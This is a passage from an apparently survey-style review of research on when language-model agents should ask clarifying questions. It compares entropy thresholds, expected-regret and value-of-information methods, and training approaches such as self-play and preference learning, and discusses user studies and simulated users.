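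The differences were smaller in a realistic task. Naszádi and colleagues trained ten copies of T5-small, a small language model, to follow building instructions in a Minecraft-like world. They then compared the model's uncertainty on instructions that human builders had carried out with its uncertainty on instructions that had prompted a question. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a random instruction that prompted a question gets a higher uncertainty than a random one that was carried out. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ten copies together scored between 0.53 and 0.65, depending on the dataset and the method of computing uncertainty. The best single copy scored between 0.49 and 0.59. As in CoDraw, the model's uncertainty was only weakly related to when people asked questions.

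The model's uncertainty did usually rise when an instruction was made less clear, though. Naszádi and colleagues took instructions that a human builder had carried out without asking and made them slightly less clear, for example by deleting the colour of the blocks. The ten copies together were more uncertain about the edited version in 92% of such pairs, and the single copy in 83%. When the edit removed the number of blocks, the figures were 79% and 62%. So better calibration helped here, and the weak match with human questions doesn't mean that missing information had no effect on the model's uncertainty.

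Measuring uncertainty at the part of the output that depended on the missing detail also helped. When the instruction lacked a colour, the best measures used only the colour words in the model's output, and the top one was higher for the damaged version in 95% of pairs. When it lacked a number, the best measure used the point where the model decided whether to stop building, with a figure of 88%. This supports the drawing agent's design, which measures the entropy of one attribute instead of the whole drawing.

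A fixed threshold would still have worked badly in Minecraft, because the model's uncertainty about clear instructions varied so much that no single value separated them from the damaged ones. Much of the variation came from the length of the input, which includes the dialogue and everything built so far. Entropy rose with input length, even over a range where the model's accuracy stayed about the same. A threshold that suits the start of a game would therefore trigger too many questions near the end. This should be less of a problem for the drawing agent, which reads only the latest exchange and the canvas.

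### How far the result carries

Testoni and Fernández conclude that people's questions may not be the best way to teach a model when to ask. Their experiments support this for their own agent, but the agent's poor results don't mean that people asked at bad moments. A person asks about the size of a tree because they are unsure about it, while the agent may already have the tree right and be unsure about the sun two turns later. Human drawers did worse with a recorded teller who couldn't answer them, which suggests that their questions helped them.

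The trained predictor was also at a disadvantage because it had learned from questions of every kind, including those about position and facial expressions, but could trigger only questions about size. Testoni and Fernández reply that it would at least ask wherever a person had asked about size, but that would be true only of a perfect predictor, and this one was far from perfect. A predictor trained only on size questions might have done better, though it would have had far fewer examples.

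The answers, however, were ideal, because they were always correct and always named one of the three sizes the model could choose from. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when answers are less than ideal. Its models had to work out which of three grids of coloured squares a person was describing, and could ask a question if they were uncertain. One of the researchers answered 116 questions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that handles images and text. The model's accuracy on these items fell from 77.6% to 74.1% after the answers, a difference of only four items but clearly not an improvement. Only 42% of the questions addressed what was unclear. The model also asked about as often on easy items as on hard ones, whereas GPT-5-mini asked on 6% of the easiest items and 17% of the harder ones.

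The small LSTM's results may also not carry over to large language models, which might be better or worse at estimating their own uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a puzzle that resembles CoDraw. A person describes a piece, and the model has to find it among 24 similar ones and put it in place. The researchers separately asked the model how likely each piece was to be the right one, and computed the entropy of those probabilities. This entropy is over candidate objects rather than the values of an attribute, but the trigger would work the same way.

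Asking when entropy passes a threshold would not have worked well. Among the pieces the models placed, entropy separated wrong placements from correct ones with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. A threshold at the median entropy would catch 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also flag 41% to 48% of the correct ones.

Entropy rose when the researchers made the descriptions vaguer. For GPT-4.1, each step lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points and raised entropy by about 0.45 bits. When they instead added pieces that looked like the right one, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step across the models, but entropy rose by less than 0.3 bits. The models often switched to one of the wrong pieces, and were almost as confident in it as they had been in the right one, instead of spreading their probability over the similar pieces.

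This fits the results from the smaller models. When an instruction leaves out size or colour, the model's entropy reflects the missing information. But when the model mistakes one object for another, its entropy can stay low, and no threshold will trigger a question. The drawing agent asked only about an attribute that tellers often left out, which is where an entropy threshold should do best.

Good calibration doesn't solve this problem. GPT-4.1 assigned probabilities averaging 0.97 when placing a piece, but it was right only 53% of the time. Poelitz and colleagues rescaled these probabilities to match the average accuracy, which cut the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16, but the AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.62. The rescaled probabilities were lower overall but no better at distinguishing the model's mistakes from its correct choices, which a trigger has to do.

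The researchers also tested how a weak signal affects people, in a study with 210 participants where the model's messages either sounded confident or expressed doubt. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to add doubt, and the model also described the piece it had chosen, participants accepted 36% of the wrong placements, compared with 78% with the original messages. When an entropy threshold decided where to add doubt, participants followed the signal but did not make better decisions.

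Someone also has to choose the threshold. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tried values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on an uncertainty score, with five language models and two sets of tasks. No value was best for every model and task. On average, 0.25 did best, with an F1 for asking of 0.464 on shopping tasks and 0.71 on household tasks, but 0.5 was almost as good. At 0.75, F1 fell to 0.291 and 0.50 because the agents missed many of the cases that called for a question. However, F1 doesn't account for the burden of questions on the user. Neither does the drawing agent's size accuracy, which is highest when the agent asks in almost every game.

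A single threshold also gives every uncertain attribute equal importance. That makes little difference in CoDraw, where a wrong size is about as serious for a balloon as for a tree. It matters more in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which applies a similar idea to image generation. Given a prompt such as "homemade breakfast on a wooden table", a language model lists the objects the image might contain, their attributes and a probability for each possible value. It also scores the importance of each object and attribute from 0 to 1. The type of wood may be just as uncertain as the cuisine, but the agent asks about the cuisine because it changes the picture more.

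## Weighing the cost of a mistake against the cost of a question

An entropy threshold doesn't account for how bad a wrong guess would be. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments to test whether people consider this when deciding whether to ask a question. They then built a model of the decision that resembles the rules some AI agents now use.

### How people decide whether to ask

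In one experiment, 125 people read short scenarios, such as a customer asking "What drinks do you have?" at a bar that serves cocktails and soft drinks. Customers were either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one of them. The menu had two or four drinks of each kind, and listing all the drinks on the longer menu took more effort. Participants chose between listing everything, only the cocktails, or only the soft drinks, and asking a clarifying question. Each participant saw one scenario for each of the four combinations of customer preference and menu length.

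With the longer menu, which made a full answer long, uncertainty about what the customer wanted raised the odds of a clarifying question about fivefold, with a plausible range of 2 to 12. With the shorter menu, uncertainty had no clear effect on whether participants asked. Instead, the odds that they listed everything rose about sevenfold.

In the other experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to act on an instruction, ask about it or do something else. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet does little harm, but mistakes in other scenarios were expensive, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Some instructions were unclear about how or by when to do something, rather than which object was meant.

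Going from no uncertainty to a little raised ratings for clarifying questions by about 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but more uncertainty didn't raise them further. Ratings for acting fell by 26 points and then by another 8. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and compare the possible actions only if they do.

There may be simpler explanations. Going from one cabinet to two raises the chance of a wrong guess from 0 to 1/2, but adding a third raises it only to 2/3. Each cabinet also had its own slider, so the average rating for acting may have fallen partly because participants spread their ratings over more cabinets.

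When mistakes were more serious, the rating for asking rose by 4.5 points and the rating for acting fell by 6.6. Tsvilodub and colleagues had also predicted that uncertainty would matter more when mistakes were serious, but this experiment showed little sign of that. A little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by 21 points when mistakes were serious and by 19 when they were minor. Only the drinks experiment clearly shows that the effect of uncertainty depends on how serious a mistake would be.

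### Expected regret

The model uses expected regret, which is the average loss from acting now compared with acting on full information:

$$\text{ExpRegret}(r^*) = \sum_{g} P(g)\,\big[\max_r U(g,r) - U(g,r^*)\big]$$

Here $P(g)$ is the probability that the user has goal $g$, $U(g,r)$ is the payoff of response $r$ under that goal, and $r^*$ is the response with the highest expected payoff. Decision theorists also call this quantity the expected value of perfect information, because it is the most payoff one should give up to learn the user's goal before acting.

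In the bar example, a short list has a payoff of 1 if it covers what the customer wants and 0 if it doesn't. A full list always has a payoff of $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the penalty for the extra effort. If $\varepsilon$ is the probability of the less likely goal, the better short list loses $\varepsilon$ on average and the full list loses $\delta$. The bartender should choose whichever loses less, so the expected regret is the smaller of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

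Suppose the two goals are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. If a full answer costs 0.8, the bartender should guess, with an expected regret of 0.5. If a full answer costs 0.2, the bartender should give it, with an expected regret of 0.2. If a question costs 0.3, the bartender should ask only in the first case, but an entropy threshold gives the same decision in both.

Tsvilodub and colleagues don't assume that people follow this rule exactly. In their model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret:

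$$P(\text{ask}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau(\text{ExpRegret} - c)}}$$

People ask half the time when the expected regret equals $c$, and a larger $\tau$ makes the change around that point sharper. The best estimates were 0.18 for $c$ and 3.6 for $\tau$. The table shows what the average estimates imply for each condition.

| Menu | Customer's goal | $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ | Entropy (bits) | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
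|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Uncertain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Long | Fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Short | Uncertain | 0.49 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Short | Fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 44% |

With the short menu, a full answer is so cheap that the expected regret stays at 0.11 however uncertain the bartender is.

The model matched how often people asked, but not everything else they did. For example, participants who gave a short list favoured the kind of drink that the scenario mentioned last. Versions of the model that ignored either the cost of a full answer or the uncertainty fitted worse, but this was an easy test to pass because either change makes the expected regret zero in every condition, so those versions can't explain why people asked more in some conditions than in others. Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't vary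 the cost of asking or compare their model with an entropy threshold, though the short-menu results already count against such a threshold.

### Whether people are too inconsistent to learn from

The CoDraw players seemed to follow no common rule about when to ask. Tsvilodub and colleagues' participants behaved more regularly, perhaps because the scenarios listed the options and how likely each goal was. CoDraw's drawers had to judge for themselves what the teller meant and how much a mistake would matter. Many mistakes in the game did little harm and could be corrected later, so drawers who didn't ask may have chosen sensibly, even when they were very uncertain.

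The experiments show a regular pattern across a group, which weakens the claim that people's questions are too inconsistent to learn from. That doesn't make those questions good training labels, because two people could still disagree about any particular scenario, and participants chose from ready-made replies. Data like these may be more useful for testing whether a model asks more when mistakes are more serious than for teaching it to ask at particular turns.

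### Agents that estimate the value of a question

Expected regret assumes that a question would reveal everything, but most questions reveal only part of what the user wants. An agent therefore needs to estimate the value of each particular question. Rao and Daumé were already ranking clarifying questions by their expected value in 2018, as Gulati and colleagues note. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, used language models for the estimates:

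$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent's beliefs $b$ are its probabilities for what the user might want, and $V(b)$ is the expected payoff of the best action given those beliefs. For each possible answer $y$ to a question, the agent estimates the answer's probability $p(y)$ and the beliefs $b_y$ it would lead to. The question's value is the expected gain in payoff from hearing the answer, $\sum_y p(y)V(b_y) - V(b)$. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the penalty for asking.

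One of Dong and colleagues' tests mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. When two candidates are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit in both tasks, but a question that would identify the right one is worth 0.5 points for the animal and 5 points for the disease.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this agent beat the best fixed rule when the penalty for each question was 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05 points. The fixed rules included confidence thresholds, for which Dong and colleagues chose the best of nine settings at each penalty. At penalties of 0.10 and 0.20, the agent did worse than the best rule. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. The agent probably overestimated the value of its questions, because with accurate estimates it wouldn't have asked questions whose penalty exceeded their benefit.

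Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent called REVOIR that also accounts for users correcting a wrong answer. It needs no training. Given an ambiguous question, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR scales these scores to sum to 1 and uses them as probabilities.
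2. The model drafts an answer and scores how well it would serve each interpretation. The average score, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of answering now.
3. The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it simulates the user's reply under every interpretation, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and scores it. The average score, minus the cost of the messages, is the value of asking that question.
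4. If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of answering now.
5. REVOIR asks the best question if that has a higher value than answering. After the user replies, it starts again.

The penalty for a message depends on its length. In the basic setting, there is no penalty up to 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1, the highest possible answer score, at twice the limit.

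Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions with a simulated user. A language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. One comparison method used an entropy threshold, and another chose questions by information gain, the drop in entropy the agent expects from the answer. ReAct is a common way of prompting an agent to reason before each action.

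| Method | Questions (no corrections allowed) | Answer score | Questions plus corrections (corrections allowed) | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| Information gain | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |

The differences in answer score are small, and answering without any questions scored 0.495. REVOIR's main advantage is that it needed fewer exchanges with the user. The entropy threshold led to twice as many questions and slightly worse answers, because the agent kept asking until it was certain, whether or not certainty improved the answer. When users could make corrections, REVOIR asked about half as many questions as before, while the other three methods asked more.

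But real users may be less helpful than the simulated one. When nine people reviewed conversations from the test, they mostly agreed with the simulated user when it accepted an answer, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real corrections can also be vague. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had people respond to an agent's plans, and 43% of the replies to a wrong plan left out what the agent needed to know, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

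At most reasoning settings, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering directly than with any of the methods that asked questions, because its answers covered several interpretations at once. When asked who played Santa in "Miracle on 34th St", it listed the actors from four versions. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, so there was no reason to ask which version the user meant.

REVOIR did better on household tasks, such as cooking an omelette for someone with unstated preferences like non-dairy milk. With a larger Llama model and examples of other users in its prompt, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions asked roughly five times as many as REVOIR but satisfied about 44%. The test barely penalized questions, so REVOIR must have stopped asking mainly because it predicted no further benefit.

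Current models are not good at finding the valuable questions on their own. Tang and colleagues gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling rides, in which a person or simulated user knew facts that the records left out. To measure how much each fact mattered, an optimisation program considered both the case where the fact held and the case where it didn't, and found the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. That loss was the fact's regret. Many important facts had a similar counterpart that made no difference to the best plan. In one task, the agent needed to know that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, but not that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40.

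Excluding one model that asked very few questions, the models learned 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, planned well when it had all the facts, with an average loss of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it had to ask for them, its first plans had an average loss of 0.60. On a set of larger problems, it asked 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37% of the important facts.

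The value of a fact can also depend on other facts. In the two-vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference by itself, but it had a regret of 0.141 once the other facts were known. An agent like REVOIR, which looks only one question ahead, could wrongly dismiss a question about the limit.

### Training a model to respond to the price of a question

The right price for a question varies. A driver may prefer a short exchange to a long spoken answer, while somebody at a desk may prefer to read several answers at once. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model that receives the prices as part of its input. It can answer directly, answer several interpretations at once, or ask one clarifying question before doing either. Its reward is

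$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions} - \beta \times \text{words in the final answer}.$$

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words the user's final answer shares with the correct one. If a question would raise the expected accuracy by 10 points, it is worth asking when the penalty $\alpha$ is 2 but not when it is 20. Adding ten words to cover a second interpretation subtracts 1 point if $\beta$ is 0.1 and 50 points if $\beta$ is 5.

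The training is a form of self-play, in which one language model plays the user and another the assistant:

1. The user model gets an ambiguous question and one of its interpretations. The assistant gets the question and the two prices.
2. The models produce 192 conversations for each question and interpretation, with different prices.
3. For each pair of prices, a program finds the sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering, that had the highest average reward across all the interpretations. Averaging prevents a lucky guess from looking like a good strategy.
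4. The assistant trains on the best conversations that followed this sequence. The whole process runs three times.

On ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, the trained Gemma 2 9B model had an average reward of 6.6. The original model averaged 1.3 when it always answered directly, −9.6 when it always asked, and −34.5 when its prompt included the penalties and it chose how to respond. Some of the gain came from learning to write better answers, since training on direct answers alone raised the reward to 3.6. On questions about financial documents, the trained model averaged 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking.

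The trained model asked questions in about 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking and 18% when the penalty was 20 points. At penalties it hadn't seen in training, it asked at rates in between. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was only prompted, asked more often as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, but gave several answers too readily.

The trained model was less reliable on individual questions. Berant and colleagues looked at cases where raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was the best choice. The model switched correctly in 45% of these cases on AmbigQA and 62% on the financial questions. Training also treated all interpretations as equally likely, so the model couldn't learn when one meaning is much more common than another.

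Weighing mistakes against questions still requires setting a penalty for each. The simplest option for questions is a fixed penalty, as in a reference game discussed later, but the actual burden of a question can depend on what else the user is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person overseeing several agents. Each agent can ask the person, search old records for the missing detail, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The person can answer only one question at a time, so every question may delay the others.

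In this model, an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. No rule that ranks the waiting questions by considering each agent separately is optimal. Wang and colleagues' rule estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy and 18% to 31% lower than those of three common rules. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed.

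### What questions cost users

These methods account for the time or effort a question takes, but questions can also change how carefully people check the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this with 180 people who used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got recommendations immediately.

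Each recommendation had three parts. Each part had to meet a stated requirement, such as installation within a week, and also involved an unstated preference, such as whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves. The assistant asked about the preferences for two of the three parts and followed the answers. The researchers picked an option at random for the remaining preferences. One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each broke one.

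Participants didn't find the questions burdensome. On average, they rated the effort of answering at 2.8 out of 7 and the usefulness of the questions at about 8 out of 10. They were somewhat more satisfied than the people who got no questions (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7) and felt better understood (5.4 against 4.9). They also asked for changes based on their own preferences less often (in 11% of cases against 19%).

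However, they checked the recommendations less carefully:

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The reading time doesn't include the time spent answering the questions, so the questions may not have saved time overall. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations fitted the participants' preferences better. But a better fit can't justify accepting more of the faulty recommendations, which still broke a stated requirement.

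Participants who answered questions were most likely to miss a fault in a part the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with such a fault, compared with 43% when the fault was in the part it hadn't asked about. For example, an assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves and follow the answer, but recommend a lock that would arrive after the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange may make this part of the decision feel settled, or that a recommendation matching people's stated preference may seem to need less checking. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

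A reward that subtracts a small penalty for the effort of answering would not account for this effect. The effect may be larger or smaller in real use, because participants didn't face the consequences of their decisions and two-thirds of the recommendations were faulty.

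## Preferring a question when it leads to a better answer later

It is hard to judge a question's value in advance, but people can often tell afterwards whether it was worth answering. Zhang and colleagues turned such judgements into a training signal in 2024, in work published at the ICLR conference in 2025. People judge the answer a question leads to, instead of showing the model when they would ask.

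### Why labels for single replies undervalue questions

Raters who compare single replies don't see the conversation that follows a clarifying question, so they tend to prefer a complete answer that happens to guess the user's intent correctly. Combining several raters' votes into one label makes this worse, because the answer that suits the majority wins and the label doesn't record the other votes.

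Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the question about the highest-paid football player. Two annotators mean soccer and one means American football. The table shows how many annotators each of the model's four possible replies satisfies.

| Reply | Judged as a single reply | Judged after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| A: names Cristiano Ronaldo | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| B: names Joe Burrow | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
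| C: asks which sport | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| D: asks which time period | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

If the annotators judge each response as a single reply, A ranks first and both questions rank last. If they answer the questions first, C ranks first because each of them then gets the right player. Question D doesn't help, because all three annotators reply "currently" and the model names Ronaldo, which satisfies the same two people as A. The method breaks ties in favor of the direct answer, so A ranks above D, and the model learns not to ask questions that don't improve the answer.

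### The training procedure

Formally, if annotator $i$ wants the answer $y_i$ and the model's final answer to them is $\hat y_i$, a reply's score is the share of the $k$ annotators who get what they wanted:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A direct answer is the same for every annotator, but an answer given after a question depends on the annotator's reply.

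Zhang and colleagues didn't recruit people for these exchanges. They used Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches for which up to five annotators each found an answer in Wikipedia. Each distinct answer became a simulated user who wanted that answer. The training then went as follows:

1. GPT-4 received 8,800 queries, each with several possible answers, and wrote a question to tell the answers apart. For half the queries, the answers came from AmbigQA's annotators. For the rest, they came from sampling Llama 2 repeatedly and keeping its different answers.
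2. A base model learned to ask by supervised fine-tuning on these questions.
3. For each new query, the fine-tuned model wrote six candidate questions, and another model wrote a direct answer.
4. A user simulator replied to each question on behalf of each user, and a separate model gave the final answers.
5. A program scored the candidates, and the model trained on pairs of better and worse ones with DPO.

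The tie rule is the only thing that discourages questions. If 99 users out of 100 mean soccer, asking satisfies one more person than answering, so asking is preferred even though the other 99 gain nothing from it. A year later, Berant and colleagues addressed this by training policies with an adjustable penalty for asking.

### What the training achieved

The tests used 1,960 AmbigQA questions, of which 1,172 count as ambiguous, with 3.7 answers each on average. The score is an F1 that compares the model's answers with the full set of wanted answers. After the model asks a clarifying question, an answer counts only if it matches what that user wanted. The three base models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards.

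| Training | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks: example questions only | 25.9 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
| Always asks: plus single-reply preferences | 28.3 | 29.5 | 30.9 |
| Always asks: plus preferences from later answers | 32.8 | 33.9 | 36.5 |
| Chooses: examples only | 21.3 | 20.3 | 28.2 |
| Chooses: plus preferences from later answers | 24.3 | 24.6 | 29.1 |

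To test single-reply preferences, Zhang and colleagues ranked the same candidate questions with Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million such preferences. Judging the questions by the later answers did 4.4 to 5.6 points better, so single-reply preferences are a poor way to tell good questions from bad ones. The comparison doesn't test whether single-reply preferences make models guess, because Starling only ranked questions against other questions.

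Some of the gain may come from hints given by the simulated user. Training raised scores on the unambiguous questions about as much as on the ambiguous ones. Gemma scored 40.7 on unambiguous questions when it always asked after the full training, compared with 26.1 for always answering. Zhang and colleagues conclude that questions can help a model find the right answer even when nothing is ambiguous. But the simulated user already knows the answer. If somebody asks who wrote a song and the model replies, "Do you mean the singer or the guitarist?", a real user couldn't say, because that is what they wanted to find out. The simulated user picks the right one, and the researchers' check for leaked answers wouldn't catch that hint. Some of the gain may also come from ambiguous questions that AmbigQA wrongly labels as unambiguous.

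The training data may even have encouraged the model to ask for hints about the answer. Only about 10% of the training queries in Natural Questions have more than one distinct answer. Each of the others has one simulated user, so a question can do better than a direct answer only if the direct answer is wrong. The model thus learned to ask when it lacked the answer, as well as when the query was ambiguous.

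### Choosing which queries to clarify

The models that could choose whether to ask a clarifying question did so for about 56% to 61% of queries, and scored well below those that always asked. With Llama 3, the model that chose scored 29.1, while picking at random between the two specialised models, and asking just as often, would have scored about 31.

The models' choices about when to ask were slightly better than random. Making the Llama 2 model ask just as often but at random lowered its score from 24.3 to 23.4. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each model made the right choice, counting a direct answer as right only if the query was unambiguous and the answer was correct. The Llama 2 model made the right choice 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choices. The other two models beat random choices by about 4 points.

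These percentages are hard to interpret because a direct answer was rarely the right choice under that definition. About 40% of the test queries were unambiguous, and the models answered perhaps a third of those correctly, so a model that always asked would have made the right choice nearly 90% of the time.

The Llama 2 model's decisions about when to ask matched AmbigQA's ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% for random choices. A separate model trained directly on such labels reached 59.0%, but always asking would have scored 59.8%. Zhang and colleagues argue that these labels are the wrong target, since a model gains nothing by asking about an ambiguity it can't resolve. Their model did produce slightly better final answers than one guided by the separate model's choices (24.3 against 23.9). Still, as with the CoDraw models, training improved the questions themselves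 much more than the decisions about when to ask them.

### Three related methods

Three other methods also judge a question by what follows it, but they differ in what counts as a good outcome.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to ask about a user's preferences before responding to everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. GPT-4 first wrote an ideal response to each request for each invented user, based on the user's full profile. One profile describes June, who owns a struggling bistro in Brooklyn. The model being trained, Mistral 7B, didn't see the profiles. For each request and user, it held ten conversations with the simulated user and was fine-tuned on the one that made the ideal response most likely.

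After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original's on 72% of requests. Training on the questions alone made the model lose its ability to respond, so the researchers also had to train it on its own responses. Training it on GPT-4's ideal responses instead taught it to invent details about the user, because those responses contained facts that had never come up in the conversation.

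STaR-GATE doesn't teach a model when to ask, because the researchers fixed the length of each conversation in advance. In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu also argue that such methods struggle to avoid irrelevant questions. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar likelihood-based ranking. With Llama 3, it scored within 0.6 points of ranking by matching final answers, but with Llama 2 it scored 5.6 points lower.

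*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which starts from conversations in which people have marked whether the assistant should ask or answer. The recorded reply is the preferred one, and a language model writes a rejected reply that does the opposite. The model being trained also produces its own reply. If it asks when it should answer, or answers when it should ask, that reply becomes the rejected one. If it chooses correctly, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the whole exchange becomes the preferred example if the final answer is good enough and the rejected example if it isn't.

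One test used questions about financial reports. If a user asks for a company's total liabilities and the table shows two years, the model should ask which year the user means. With only 50 training conversations, ACT scored 82.2 on choosing between asking and answering, versus 69.0 for supervised fine-tuning (the score is the average of the F1 for each choice). Simulating the rest of the conversation helped most with using the user's reply. Without it, the choice score fell only to 81.4, but the score for answers given after a clarifying question fell from 57.2 to 50.1.

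On a set of reading-comprehension questions, ACT had no consistent advantage in choosing when to ask. Chen and colleagues say their biggest limitation is assuming that the labels of when to ask are objective. The disagreement among CoDraw's annotators shows how doubtful this assumption can be. Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't need such labels, because it ranks a question by the answers it leads to.

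**CollabLLM.** Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply according to how the conversation is likely to go afterwards. For each candidate reply, a simulator plays out three possible continuations of up to two further turns. The reward is the average over these of

$$R = \text{task score} - \min(\lambda \times \text{length}, 1) + \text{interactivity}.$$

The task score might be whether a program passes its tests. The length is the amount of text in the conversation, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for it. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

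In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply guesses at the details and wrongly removes common words, while the other asks about the details. A language model that judged the helpfulness of each reply on its own scored the guess higher. The reward from simulated turns was clearly higher for the question, which led to a program that passed every test. This single case is direct evidence that judging one reply at a time can favour guessing.

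After training on programming tasks, the model asked a clarifying question on 52.8% of the ambiguous items in the reading-comprehension set, compared with 16.3% for the original Llama 3.1 8B. But it also asked one on 27.7% of the clear items, up from 9.6%. The interactivity score may have contributed to this over-asking. The judge's instructions reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so the model was rewarded partly for asking, regardless of the result.

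Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with the trained model, the original model, or an untrained version told to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% faster. People using the trained model also finished 15.6% faster than those using the version told to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. Some people complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

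### How much depends on the simulated user

All four methods train on replies from a language model playing the user, so the model being trained can adapt to that particular simulator. STaR-GATE's win rate fell from 72% to 65% when a different model played the user, and with another substitute it reached at most 62%. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that the substitutes may have been worse at playing the user, and recommend training with several simulators. Zhang and colleagues used a small trained simulator during training and GPT-4 in the tests, which guards against the quirks of one simulator but not against a flaw both share, such as having access to the answer.

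Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of how this affects real users, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the user simulator. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, the usual approach, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 people writing blog posts, stories or personal statements, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%.

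The failure didn't show up in simulation, where the first assistant's average score with its own training partner had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. A larger role-playing model didn't help either, although a larger fine-tuned one did. Suh and colleagues trained for general helpfulness, so their result doesn't show how well training to ask clarifying questions carries over to real people. Their result is also partly at odds with CollabLLM, which used a role-playing simulator and still did better with real users. CollabLLM's simulator was given the finished document or program its user wanted, and the reward included a check against that goal, which may have made the training less dependent on how the simulated user talked.

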